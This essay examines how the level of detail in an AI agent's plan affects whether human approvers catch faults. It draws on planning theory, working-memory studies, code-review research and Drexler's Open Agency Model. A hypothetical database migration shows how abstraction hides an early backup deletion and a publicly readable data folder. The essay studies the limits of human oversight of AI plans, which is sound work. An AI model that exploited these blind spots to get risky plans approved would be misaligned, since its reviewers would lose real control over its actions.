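# How much detail should a plan show to the people who must approve it?

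## What is a plan's level of abstraction, and why does it matter to a reviewer?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as editing a file, running a command on a server, or sending a payment. As a common safeguard, the agent writes a plan describing the actions it intends to take, and a person approves or rejects it. The system that writes the plan is the planner, the system that carries it out is the executor (often the same model), and the person who approves or rejects it is the reviewer. Each line of a plan has a level of abstraction, which is the amount of underlying action it stands for, anything from one command to a week of work.

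Most of the vocabulary for this comes from automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models. *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Haddawy, Doan and Goodwin, 2013) uses the simplest definition of a plan, a sequence of actions. Hierarchical planning adds tasks that are too large to perform directly. *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual version, Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) planning. An executor can perform a primitive task directly, but the planner must first replace an abstract task with smaller tasks by applying a rule called a method. For example, if the plan is ω c ω″, where c is an abstract task and ω and ω″ are the sequences before and after it, a method that turns c into the sequence ω′ gives the new plan ω ω′ ω″. The planner repeats this until only primitive tasks remain.

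A refinement is one way of filling in an abstract task, and a task can have several. Köhn and colleagues' planner for the computer game Minecraft has two methods for building a railing. The first places both end blocks and then the row between them, and the second works from one end to the other. Both produce the same railing, but a reviewer can't tell from the words "build a railing" which order the builder will follow.

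The substitutions form a tree. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) defines the initial task as the root, the abstract tasks as the inner nodes and the executable actions as the leaves. Such a tree is a plan hierarchy, which is the same plan written at several levels of detail, with each step linked to the more detailed steps under it. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) defines a successful plan as the fully expanded sequence of primitive actions, so for a machine only the leaves count as a finished plan. A person usually starts near the top of the tree, with a few inner nodes showing and everything below them hidden. A step shown only by its label is a collapsed step.

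### A database on the move

Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's customer database to a new host. Its plan can be written as 5 phases, 30 steps or 600 commands, with 6 steps in each phase and 20 commands in each step. The phases are "prepare the new host", "move the data", "switch the applications over", "clean up the old system" and "hand over to the operations team". The table shows the second and fourth phases at all three levels.

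| Level | Moving the data | Cleaning up |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | 2. Move the data | 4. Clean up the old system |
| Steps | 7. Pause changes to the old database<br>8. Export the customer records to a file<br>9. Upload the file to a storage folder<br>10. Download the file to the new host<br>11. Load the file into the new database<br>12. Delete the storage folder | 19. Stop the old database<br>20. Cancel its scheduled jobs<br>21. Revoke its passwords<br>22. Delete the stored backups<br>23. Erase the old disks<br>24. Close the old hosting account |
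| Commands (excerpt) | Under step 9:<br>161. Create the folder "transfer"<br>162. Set folder access to "anyone with the link"<br>163. Upload part 1 of the file<br>(17 more) | Under step 22:<br>421. Delete Monday's backup<br>422. Delete Tuesday's backup<br>(18 more) |

This plan has two faults. Step 22 deletes the company's only backups, but the agent doesn't check the new copy for missing or damaged records until step 26, in the hand-over phase. If that check fails, the company has nothing to restore from. The second fault is command 162, which lets anyone with the link read the customers' records until step 12 deletes the folder.

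Most reviewers would send the plan back if they knew of either fault. Each fault is therefore a consequential detail, meaning one that would change the reviewer's decision. The agent could easily fix both by running step 26 before it starts cleaning up and restricting the folder to the two machines that need it. But neither fault is visible in the five phases, which read like any competent outline of a database move.

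### Two ways to lose a detail

*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) restates Fausto Giunchiglia and Toby Walsh's general 1992 definition of abstraction as a mapping from a detailed description to a simpler one that preserves desirable properties and omits unnecessary details. Which properties are desirable and which details are unnecessary depends on what the description is for. According to *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), work on hierarchical planning has mainly aimed at making planning more efficient. But a detail that a planner can safely ignore while looking for a way to transfer the data may determine whether a person would allow the transfer.

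That work also separates two easily confused ways to shorten a plan. One is to group several actions under a single name, as a macro does. The other is to drop something from the description of the world, such as a condition that must hold before an action can begin, as the early planner ABSTRIPS did.

Grouping steps hides what happens between them. To merge two actions into one, Haddawy and colleagues' planner pairs each possible outcome of the first with each possible outcome of the second, then joins their conditions, multiplies their probabilities and composes their effects. The merged action keeps the starting conditions and the end effects but loses every state in between. In phase 2, step 9 makes the records readable by strangers, and step 12 ends that access by removing the folder, so the two effects cancel when composed. An accurate summary of phase 2 by its end effects would therefore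 be "the records are on the new host and the folder is gone", which omits the hours in which the folder was open.

The lost backups are a different case because their absence is an end effect, meaning that it still holds when phase 4 finishes. A merged action built by the rules of Haddawy and colleagues would have to list this effect, but the English label "clean up the old system" lists no effects. Results about formal merged actions therefore do not automatically apply to such labels.

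When a planner leaves out a variable, showing more steps may not restore it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes this kind of abstraction as grouping together states that do not differ in the characteristics being tracked. If the steps record where the data is but not who can read it, a private folder and a public folder are the same state. Expanding phase 2 into its six steps does not help, because "upload the file to a storage folder" is true of both. Access reappears only at command 162, because the storage software has a setting for it. If the agent had relied on a default setting that was public, even the 600 commands would not have shown who could read the data. Likewise, if the action of deleting backups omits the condition "the new copy has passed its check", a plan that deletes them before the check looks as sound as one that deletes them afterward.

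A reviewer can recover a detail grouped under a label by expanding the label. But if the detail was omitted along with a variable, the reviewer can recover it only if a lower level of the plan tracks that variable, and may have no sign that anything is missing.

A single line can also stand for a choice that nobody has made yet. "Move the data" could mean using a direct encrypted connection, a disk sent by courier, or the storage folder. Haddawy and colleagues handle such lines by treating the abstract action as "one of these" and giving it ranges instead of single values. In their medical example, an abstract diagnostic test costs between $120 and $300, depending on which test the doctor orders. The width of the range measures how much the line leaves open. Plans written in ordinary language rarely include ranges, so a reviewer can't tell from "move the data" alone whether one method remains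 or ten.

### Readable or complete

A reviewer can read and understand the five phases in under a minute, but will approve the plan without learning of either fault. Both faults are in the 600 commands, which the reviewer may not read.

Even a reviewer who read every command might miss the problem with the backups. No single command is objectionable, since companies routinely delete old backups. The harm comes from deleting them before the check, and sixty lines of other work separate the last deletion (command 440) from the start of the check (command 501), more than anyone can keep in mind at once. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes how a series of calls to outside software, each permitted individually, can add up to an outcome that nobody would permit. It also notes that having an interface for approving an agent's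 plans does not show that people notice every hazard.

The middle-level plan reveals one fault more clearly than the other. A careful reader of its 30 steps can find "delete the stored backups" at step 22 and the check at step 26, and may well notice that the deletion comes before the check. But the steps don't show that the folder is open. A moderate amount of detail therefore doesn't guarantee a moderate amount of safety, because what the reviewer learns depends on which variables the steps include.

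Köhn and colleagues offer some evidence that the level of abstraction affects people. They recruited users online to build a house or a bridge in Minecraft from instructions at one of three levels. The low-level version described every block. The high-level version named whole parts, such as "build a railing on the other side" in place of seven block-by-block instructions. The third version taught users how to build a part the first time and then referred to it by name. On the bridge, users given the teaching version finished faster than those given the high-level version and were more satisfied than those given the low-level version. On the house, users built the walls fastest with the high-level version, presumably because everyone knows what a wall is and a short label works when the reader can correctly fill in the details.

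The comparison with approval is limited. Those users were following instructions, and the researchers measured speed and satisfaction, not whether anyone caught a mistake. Their system also worked out every named part block by block before giving an instruction, to make sure the instruction would succeed. A reviewer who reads "clean up the old system" also has to interpret the label, and will probably choose a sensible meaning, but has no wall to look at that would show the agent meant something else.

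The teaching version suggests easing the tradeoff by mixing levels of abstraction. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* makes a related distinction between uniform abstraction, which ignores a variable everywhere, and nonuniform abstraction, which ignores it only under some conditions. For example, a plan could mention access rights only where data leaves the company's own machines. It could also vary the detail by phase, leaving phases 1 and 3 as labels, expanding phases 4 and 5 into steps, and expanding phase 2 into steps with the twenty commands of step 9 written out. That plan would be 39 lines long and contain both faults.

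Only someone who already knows where the faults are could pick those 39 lines. If each phase can appear as one line or as six steps, and each step as one line or as its commands, a phase has 1 + 2⁶ = 65 possible presentations, and the whole plan of five phases has 65⁵, or about 1.16 billion. Deciding how much detail to show means deciding where the detail goes as well as how long the plan should be.

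### Plans as objects people can inspect

In AI safety, the question arises most directly from *The Open Agency Model*, in which the researcher Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work among people and separate AI systems. People supply goals as prompts, and various generative models produce competing plans. Separate systems compare and criticise the plans, other systems carry out the chosen one in small increments, and independent monitoring guides revisions. The plan becomes an external object that exists before anyone acts on it, whereas much early thinking about dangerous AI pictured a single powerful agent whose plans stay inside it, possibly uninterpretable and in effect secret. *Role Architectures*, a companion piece, leaves the decision to people, calling choice "a human function", and has AI systems help to evaluate and explain. Drexler's later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable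 World*, also has humans choose among plans, advised by AI systems that identify problems and clarify trade-offs.

A good part of this design's safety comes from safeguards around the reviewer, such as rival planners, critics and small reversible actions. But its value for human oversight depends on whether people can judge the plans they are shown, which the original post discusses only briefly. According to a footnote, plan descriptions are necessarily interpretable by the components that must act on them, and "(with caveats)" may also be interpretable by humans. The footnote adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

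Readers raised the gap between those two kinds of interpretability. In the comments on Drexler's post, one defender of the model argued that people could see the plans because they must be in a format another AI can interpret. But he or she conceded that a task such as nanoscale surgery could involve terabytes of machine instructions, which humans could not check and would have to leave to other AIs. Another commenter, under *Role Architectures*, predicted that AI systems talking to each other in human language would eventually encode things a human reader cannot see. The respondent agreed that "using the forms of human language does not ensure interpretability by humans", but argued that plans are a special case because they call for concrete actions, which gives them a basic form of interpretability.

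The database plan shows how little that basic form helps a reviewer. Its 600 commands are concrete, and the server will interpret every one of them. The objection therefore seems right, but it applies to relying on a plan's format. The model can still hold if something else lets reviewers judge plans.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes systems for biomedical research that would describe a proposal by its anticipated consequences for people, together with predictive models of human concerns that would direct "scarce human attention". In the database example, one added line would help the reviewer a great deal: "during the transfer, anyone with the link can read the customer records". That line doesn't belong to any particular level of the hierarchy. It is far shorter than the twenty commands under step 9 and tells a reviewer more, but some system has to derive it from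 command 162 and decide that the reviewer would want to know it.

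## How much of a plan can a reviewer hold in mind?

To catch the backup fault in the database plan, a reviewer has to connect the deletion in step 22 with the check in step 26. That requires working memory, which keeps information ready while people think. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review of the field, this information lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless people keep rehearsing it. Working memory also holds very few things at once, though psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about how few.

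### Seven items or four

George Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it back. They could repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry some 23 bits in total. They could also repeat about five one-syllable words drawn from a list of 1,000, though each word carries about 10 bits. If memory had a fixed capacity in bits, they would have managed only two or three words. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of units, which he called chunks, and that the amount of information in each chunk hardly matters. He treated seven as a rough figure and suspected that its appearance in several unrelated kinds of experiment was a coincidence.

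Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) puts the limit at about four chunks on average, with a range of three to five. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. For example, the string "fbicbsibmirs" is twelve letters to most readers but four chunks to anyone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Higher estimates come largely from experiments that give people time to rehearse a list and group its items, so seven remembered items may be only three or four chunks. Cowan therefore counted only experiments that make such grouping difficult, for example by flashing up too many items at once or by having people repeat a word aloud while they memorise.

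In one common test, a screen briefly shows N coloured squares and then shows them again, and the person says whether a particular square has changed colour. Suppose the person remembers k of the squares and guesses about the rest, with even odds of being right. The tested square is one of the remembered ones with probability k/N, so the chance of a correct answer is k/N + ½(1 − k/N), whether or not the colour changed. If h is the success rate on changed squares and c is the success rate on unchanged squares, then h + c = 1 + k/N, so k = N(h + c − 1). By this formula, someone who sees eight squares and is right 75% of the time on both kinds of trial remembers four of them.

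Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list rival estimates of between five and seven, rather than four, and tried to find out why they differ. They compared the coloured squares with a task in which people first learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, then see a figure that combines several features and press all the matching keys. This task gave an estimate about one unit higher than briefly shown squares did. The researchers attribute the gap to the squares procedure itself, which they say uses up one unit that Cowan's count leaves out. Showing the squares for five seconds also raised the estimate, probably because people had time to group them.

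If that explanation is right, a reviewer can hold fewer steps in mind than even the low figure suggests, because judging a plan also means keeping a question in mind, such as "could we still restore the data at this point?" On any of these estimates, 30 unrelated steps would be far too many to hold at once. But the steps of a plan are related, and how many chunks they form depends on the reader.

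### Chess boards and computer programs

The classic evidence comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), which tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. On real middle-game positions, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master lost his advantage, placing about two pieces correctly while the beginner placed about three. So the master's advantage came from seeing familiar groups where the beginner saw separate pieces, not simply from a better memory.

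To find out what the groups were, Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and filmed their glances between the two boards. Players seldom paused more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance, so the researchers treated longer pauses as boundaries between chunks. They proposed that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to fetch the pieces from long-term memory.

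That experiment had three players, so it could show a large effect but not a small one. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments with random boards, including the original. The strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand times. The advantage was small, about one extra piece on random boards for every 400 chess rating points, compared with about five on real positions. Gobet and Simon's main explanation is that a master knows so many patterns that a few appear on a random board by chance.

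Other findings led to larger changes in the theory. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* reports that masters can recall several boards shown one after another, and that distracting tasks barely affect their recall. Neither result would be expected if masters relied on a few short-lived labels. *Expert Chess Memory* confirmed the two-second boundary but found that its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. It also added templates to the theory, which are large ready-made structures in long-term memory. The basic result still holds, but these revisions make it hard to convert "four chunks" into a number of lines that an expert can follow.

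A computer program is more like an agent's plan than a chessboard is. In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) showed 53 programmers a 31-line program. Half of the programmers saw it in working order, and half saw it with the lines scrambled. Five times, they studied it for two minutes and then wrote down what they remembered. Experts clearly outdid beginners only on the working version. By the fifth attempt, every expert who had seen that version could reproduce the line that opens its first loop, and none of the beginners could. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only six experts, three for each version, but the pattern matches the one found in chess.

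Their second experiment is more relevant to writing a plan. Programmers memorised 21 keywords of the language and recited them many times, and the researchers inferred each person's groupings from the words that person always recited together. The experts grouped the keywords by what they do in a program, and their groupings were very similar. One beginner seems to have grouped them by first letter and length. Another strung them into phrases such as "true is real then false". An agent that groups its steps can't assume that the reviewer will see the same groups, particularly if the reviewer is new to the subject.

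### Steps and the connections between them

Many of the worst faults in a plan come from how its steps interact, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of steps. A plan of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is 10 pairs for the five phases, 435 for the 30 steps and 179,700 for the 600 commands. Counting pairs understates the problem, because some faults involve three steps, and 30 steps contain 4,060 groups of three. The backup fault is one of these, since the old disks could still supply the data if step 23 didn't also erase them before the check.

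But these totals overstate the burden on the reviewer. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, a critique of how researchers measure the difficulty of complex problems, argues that counting all the variables or relations in a system is misleading, since only those a person must consider at the same time make a decision complex. A reviewer who asks at each line "which copies of the data exist now?" makes 30 small judgments, not 435, and reaches step 26 knowing that no backup is left. The 435 pairs of steps are all places where a fault could be, but their number is a poor measure of how much the reviewer must hold in mind at any one moment, and a reviewer with a good question never has to check most of them.

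In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) measured a separate limit, which is how much people can relate at one moment. They asked 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading statistical results to match bar charts with written descriptions of how several factors interact. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Each further variable changed the differences produced by the others. To separate the difficulty of relating variables from the amount of material, the researchers compared a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had about as much text and as many bars. People were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

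These highly educated participants struggled because they could not relate that many variables at once, not because they forgot any, since the charts stayed in view throughout. A University of Queensland (2005) news release on the study reports that their confidence fell along with their performance, and that an overloaded worker may simplify a task by leaving something out and so make the wrong decision. In plan review, that would presumably mean judging each step by itself, which is how a reviewer misses the backup fault.

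Most people can relate the three steps behind the backup fault once they have picked them out. The same reviewer might miss a fault that depended on five conditions at once, even with all five on one page. However, Halford and colleagues chose problems that are hard to break into parts, and most plans are easier to break up.

Reviewers may also lose track of the order of a plan's steps. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of varying length and tested them on one word at a time. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word that wasn't on it. They remembered the words but lost track of where each one belonged. If plans work the same way, a reviewer at the end of a long plan may remember that it deletes some backups and checks the new copy,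 but be wrong or unsure about which comes first, and the order of those steps is the problem with this plan.

The most direct evidence about reviewers comes from software, where developers routinely read one another's changes before accepting them. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 participants, mostly professional developers, review one small and two larger changes to a real program. The researchers had planted extra defects, and they measured each participant's working memory capacity. People with more capacity tended to find more of the "delocalized" defects, which a reviewer can recognise only by comparing separate parts of the code. The association was moderate, and other factors influenced it. For other types of defect it was "almost non-existing".

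In the database plan, deleting the backups too early is a delocalized fault. Command 162 is not, and a reviewer with an ordinary memory who reads and understands that one line will object to it. Adding detail therefore lets reviewers see command 162 but moves the deletion and the check further apart. The experiment compared people with better and worse memories and did not change the load on anyone's memory, so it doesn't prove that moving related steps closer together would help, though it does make that sensible to try.

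### Detail that helps novices and hinders experts

If an expert reads in larger units than a novice, the two may need different amounts of detail, and research on teaching suggests that they do. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), Slava Kalyuga and colleagues gathered studies in which instruction that helped beginners lost its advantage, or did harm, as learners gained knowledge. Worked examples are a typical case. They give beginners a method for solving a problem, but a more advanced student already has one and uses up working memory reconciling the written steps with it, for no benefit. A 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues also found that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, while those with more knowledge did better with less.

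These studies measured learning, which is different from reviewing a plan. A student who already knows a method loses nothing by skipping the explanation. But a database administrator who knows how to copy a database still has to check whether this agent will do it the usual way, and any departure may be in a line that looks routine. The case for sparing experts the detail is therefore weaker in approval than in teaching. Extra detail still burdens reviewers, though, because every routine command they read takes attention from the unusual ones.

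### A step the reviewer already knows

The best size for a step is one that the reviewer already understands as a single unit. An administrator reads "restore last night's backup on the new host" as one familiar operation and knows roughly what it involves, what can go wrong and how long it takes. The head of sales, asked to approve the same plan because it affects customer records, may not. That reviewer needs the step spelled out or put in familiar terms, such as "sales staff will not see orders placed after midnight".

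An agent can't overcome this limit by inventing labels. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to remember strings of binary digits by renaming them in groups, so that 101 becomes 5. After five or ten minutes of study their spans grew, but by less than the grouping should have allowed, because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat a string of about 40 binary digits. Reviewers who meet a new heading like "migration finalisation" are in the same position as Smith's beginners. The heading shortens the page, but they still have to work out what it covers.

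Familiar labels carry the opposite risk, since the reviewer translates them too easily. Miller notes that people often remember an event by the description they gave it, and later recreate details that fit the description. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's ideas to planning tasks, explains that combining several variables into one lightens the load but temporarily cuts the person off from the relations between them. A driver who reads speed off a dial has one number to deal with, but can't tell from it how the speed would change if the distance or time changed. An administrator who reads "clean up the old system" likewise has one item to deal with, and will probably assume that the check has already been done, whereas the sales manager might have asked what the phrase meant.

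The chess master in Chase and Simon's experiment complained afterward that some of the positions looked "unreasonable". He could notice this because he had seen the pieces. If he had seen only the name of a standard opening, he would have pictured the standard position. None of the memory experiments tested whether experts miss an altered detail behind a familiar name, so we don't know how often reviewers do. Still, guarding against it takes little effort. A plan should use a familiar label for a step only when the step contains what the label normally implies, and it should state any departure in the same line, as in "clean up the old system, including the backups, before checking the new copy".

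The figures of four and seven also don't set a maximum number of lines for a plan. Cowan excludes experiments in which the display stays visible while people answer, because they can empty their working memory and fill it again, and a written plan stays visible too. With enough time, a reviewer can work through 30 steps or 300, take notes and go back. Reviewers may well find fewer faults in longer material, as they did with larger code changes in Baum and colleagues' study, but a limit of four chunks doesn't predict where that decline begins.

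Having everything on the page has limits too, as the Halford experiment showed. In *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*, Raemon (2019) describes a colleague's diagram of what makes workers productive. He could understand any part of it but couldn't explain the whole, even while looking at it. The colleague replied by showing him her first draft, which was far worse, and credited someone else with making it readable by sorting the same factors into tiers. This is only an anecdote, but both drafts held the same information, and the tiered one left the reader less work in relating the factors to each other.

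Reviewers also have to know what to reread. A reviewer who reaches step 26 without suspecting a problem has no reason to go back to step 22. Adding "if this check fails, no backup remains" to step 26 could remove the need to go back.

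## Do reviewers miss more when there is more to read?

According to research on information overload, extra information improves people's decisions up to a point and worsens them after that. If the same is true of plans, every plan has a best length, and an agent that goes past it worsens the reviewer's decision even when each added line is true.

### Shoppers with too many facts

Much of the debate goes back to two experiments on shopping that the psychologist Jacob Jacoby and his colleagues published in 1974. They varied the number of brands and the number of facts given about each. Participants also described their ideal product, and a choice counted as correct if they picked the brand closest to it. In the first experiment, correct choices seemed to become less common once the total amount of information grew large. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby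 et al. (1974) repeated the test with 192 housewives and cautiously concluded that the results "tend to confirm" a limit on how much information consumers can use.

Critics objected to the scoring because someone who picks blindly from four brands will be right 25% of the time, but from sixteen only about 6%. The share of correct choices will therefore fall as the list grows, even if people use the facts equally well. J. Edward Russo's 1974 reply, *More Information Is Better*, reanalysed the first experiment with this in mind and argued that the data did not show a fall. More facts about each brand appeared to help.

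Later experiments didn't settle the matter. In 1982 the marketing researcher Naresh Malhotra found that people were overloaded when they had to consider ten or more options, or 15 or more attributes. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 50 experiments on whether a larger choice makes people less satisfied or less willing to choose. The average effect was close to zero, and they could not identify conditions that reliably produce an effect. But a reviewer usually has one plan and can only accept or reject it, so findings about the number of options hardly apply, and Malhotra's result on attributes is more relevant.

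Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles and judged that researchers had confirmed the upside-down U after much dispute. They searched for terms such as "information overload" and kept articles in which it was a main subject, which probably favoured researchers who already believed in overload. They also found that many researchers define overload as having more to process than the available time allows.

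Time pressure may explain much of the disagreement. In *Information Overload and Worker Performance*, Buchanan and Kock report that a 1992 experiment by Hahn and colleagues found that people without time pressure kept making better decisions as they got more information. Only hurried people's decisions improved and then got worse. An experiment on groups found that the amount of information mattered and time pressure did not, so this explanation is uncertain. Still, it makes sense that someone with a free afternoon can work through detail that would overwhelm someone with five minutes. If so, how long a plan can safely be depends largely on how long the reviewer will spend on it.

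More reading can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Collins's *Additional information* describes an experiment in which professional horse-race handicappers predicted winners from 5 facts, then 10, 20 and 40. With 5 facts, they picked 17% of the winners and expected to pick 19%. With 40, they still picked 17% but expected to pick more than 30%. If reviewers behave the same way, someone who has read all 600 commands of the database plan may approve it more confidently than someone who read the 30 steps, without judging it any more accurately.

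### The advice to review 200 lines at a time

Those experiments tested how well people choose or predict, whereas reviewers look for faults. Code review, which Baum and colleagues used in their experiment, is a closer match, and researchers have measured it far more thoroughly than plan approval. It is also under growing strain because AI assistants produce code faster than people can check it, as Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*.

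Many programmers know the advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. It comes from a study, summarised in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, at the technology company Cisco. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines, and the article calls 400 the absolute maximum. It also advises reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour.

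Smart Bear, the company that ran the study, sold the software that Cisco's reviewers were using and has since cited the study in its marketing. That is a reason for care, but a more serious problem is that Smart Bear didn't give reviewers the same code in long and short portions. Cisco's developers reviewed whatever their colleagues had written, and large changes may differ from small ones in many ways besides length. For example, a change that renames something in every file will be long and have few defects per line, however carefully people read it.

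Defects found per thousand lines is also a problematic measure. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on a 200-line change and an hour on a 1,000-line change, and finds ten defects in each. By this measure, the reviewer was five times less effective on the longer change, finding 10 defects per thousand lines instead of 50. Whether the longer review was worse depends on how many defects the change contained. The reviewer missed none if there were only ten, but missed 40 if there were 50, and four more hours might have turned those up. The Cisco study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so it can't distinguish these cases.

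Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical reading of the full chapter, gives some reason to take the problem seriously. The chapter says that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour whatever the size of the change, on the evidence that 94% of reviews had a rate below 20 defects an hour. But that is only an upper limit, and an easy one to stay under, since 61% of the 300 reviews that the researchers examined for defects had found none.

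AgileConnection's article gets the advice to stop after an hour by dividing a maximum of 400 lines by a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour, though Conley's account of the chapter also mentions a sharp drop in effectiveness at about that point. The average Cisco review covered 1,280 lines, which would take more than three hours at the maximum speed. A few enormous changes may have inflated the average, but some reviewers were surely skimming. Much of the apparent effect of length in this study could therefore be due to reviewers spending too little time on each line.

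One of the study's findings is relevant to plans that include explanations. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Writing the notes may have led authors to correct their own mistakes first, or the notes may have biased the reviewers. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes. Conley suspected the second, because he had found that he disagrees less when somebody is guiding him through the code. The study didn't report how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

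### Being last on the list

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about order. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change of five short files. The researchers hid one bug in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and swapped those two files for a random half of the participants.

One bug denied a discount to some customers who were entitled to it under the program's documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants found it (61%). When the file came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The odds of finding it, meaning finders divided by non-finders, were 64% lower in last place. The other bug was a missing "break", an instruction that stops the program from running on into the next case. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference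 that could easily be chance. Some later papers restate the first result as bugs being 64% more likely to be found in the first file, which confuses odds with probability and leaves out the second bug.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two bugs take different amounts of effort to find. A missing "break" is a familiar pattern, and one participant who found it reported looking for it out of habit. To find the discount bug, a reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the code and notice that they disagree. This explanation is plausible, but with only two bugs it is still a guess. If it is right, reviewers of the database plan may miss the backup fault, which takes more thought to notice than command 162 does and comes late in the plan.

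The participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes against 6.1. The shorter reading time could partly explain why they missed the discount bug. Yet 73% denied that the bug's position had affected whether they found it. Developers worry more about file order in general than about its effect on their own most recent review. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and 64% were concerned that the usual alphabetical order of files might cause them to miss bugs.

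### Very small changes and very large ones

The same team then looked for signs of such misses in the history of real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) collected 330,343 pull requests (sets of changes that a developer submits for review) from 182 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each pull request changed at least two files. The researchers found 756,814 cases where somebody later changed one of these files again, and checked whether that next change was a bug fix by looking for words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in the developer's description. They took a bug fix as a sign that the earlier review had missed something.

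Files listed first needed a fix 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for files listed 30th. With so many cases, chance can't explain the difference, but it is small. Files that later needed a fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others.

Unexpectedly, more than 60% of files in bundles of two or three needed a fix, compared with 35.1% in bundles of ten and over 59% in bundles of more than twenty. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not show reviewers enough of the surrounding material to judge it, while a very large one may leave them too little attention for each file. The data on comments support the second explanation, since each extra file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, ten extra files lower the odds by about 60% (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.4).

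The evidence for the first half is weaker. Developers often make very small changes to patch code that already has problems, and such code is likely to need another patch soon, however well anyone reviews it. The researchers didn't control for how complex or troublesome each file was, and they warn against treating ten files as an ideal. Their measure also leaves out every file that nobody changed again, which would exclude many successful reviews. And a later fix may address a bug that existed before the review, or a requirement that changed afterward.

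Even so, the idea that a change can be too small to judge fits the database plan. A reviewer who saw only step 22, "delete the stored backups", could not know that the check comes later. Splitting a long plan into short pieces for separate approval would make each piece easier to read but would hide the fault.

### When almost every line is harmless

Faults are also rare in long plans, a problem that code review data can't easily show. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed about 30%. Psychologists call this the prevalence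 effect.

Later work by Wolfe's group attributes the effect mainly to a change in people's standard for reporting that they see something, not to a loss of eyesight or skill. Someone who has seen ninety harmless bags in a row passes the next one more quickly and needs more evidence to stop it. That is reasonable if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag needlessly.

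Some of the extra misses when targets are rare may be hasty clicks. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people take back their last answer, and the extra misses largely disappeared. But Wolfe's group then found that people still missed many rare targets in more realistic baggage pictures, even when they could correct their answers. So being able to reread a line before accepting, as plan reviewers usually can, may not be enough to prevent these misses.

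How this applies to plans depends on whether a single picture corresponds to one line or to a whole plan. If it corresponds to a line, one dangerous command among 600 has a prevalence of about 0.2%, well below any in the 2005 experiment, and a reviewer who has spent an hour reading 400 harmless commands has learned to expect harmless ones. But volunteers in these experiments gave one answer after searching a whole picture of many objects, much as a reviewer gives one answer after reading a whole plan. If the picture corresponds to the plan, prevalence is the share of plans that contain a serious fault. As an agent improves, that share falls, so its reviewers would expect to find fewer faults and would miss a larger share of the faults that remain. Nobody seems to have tested either version on written plans, where reading and reasoning matter more than looking.

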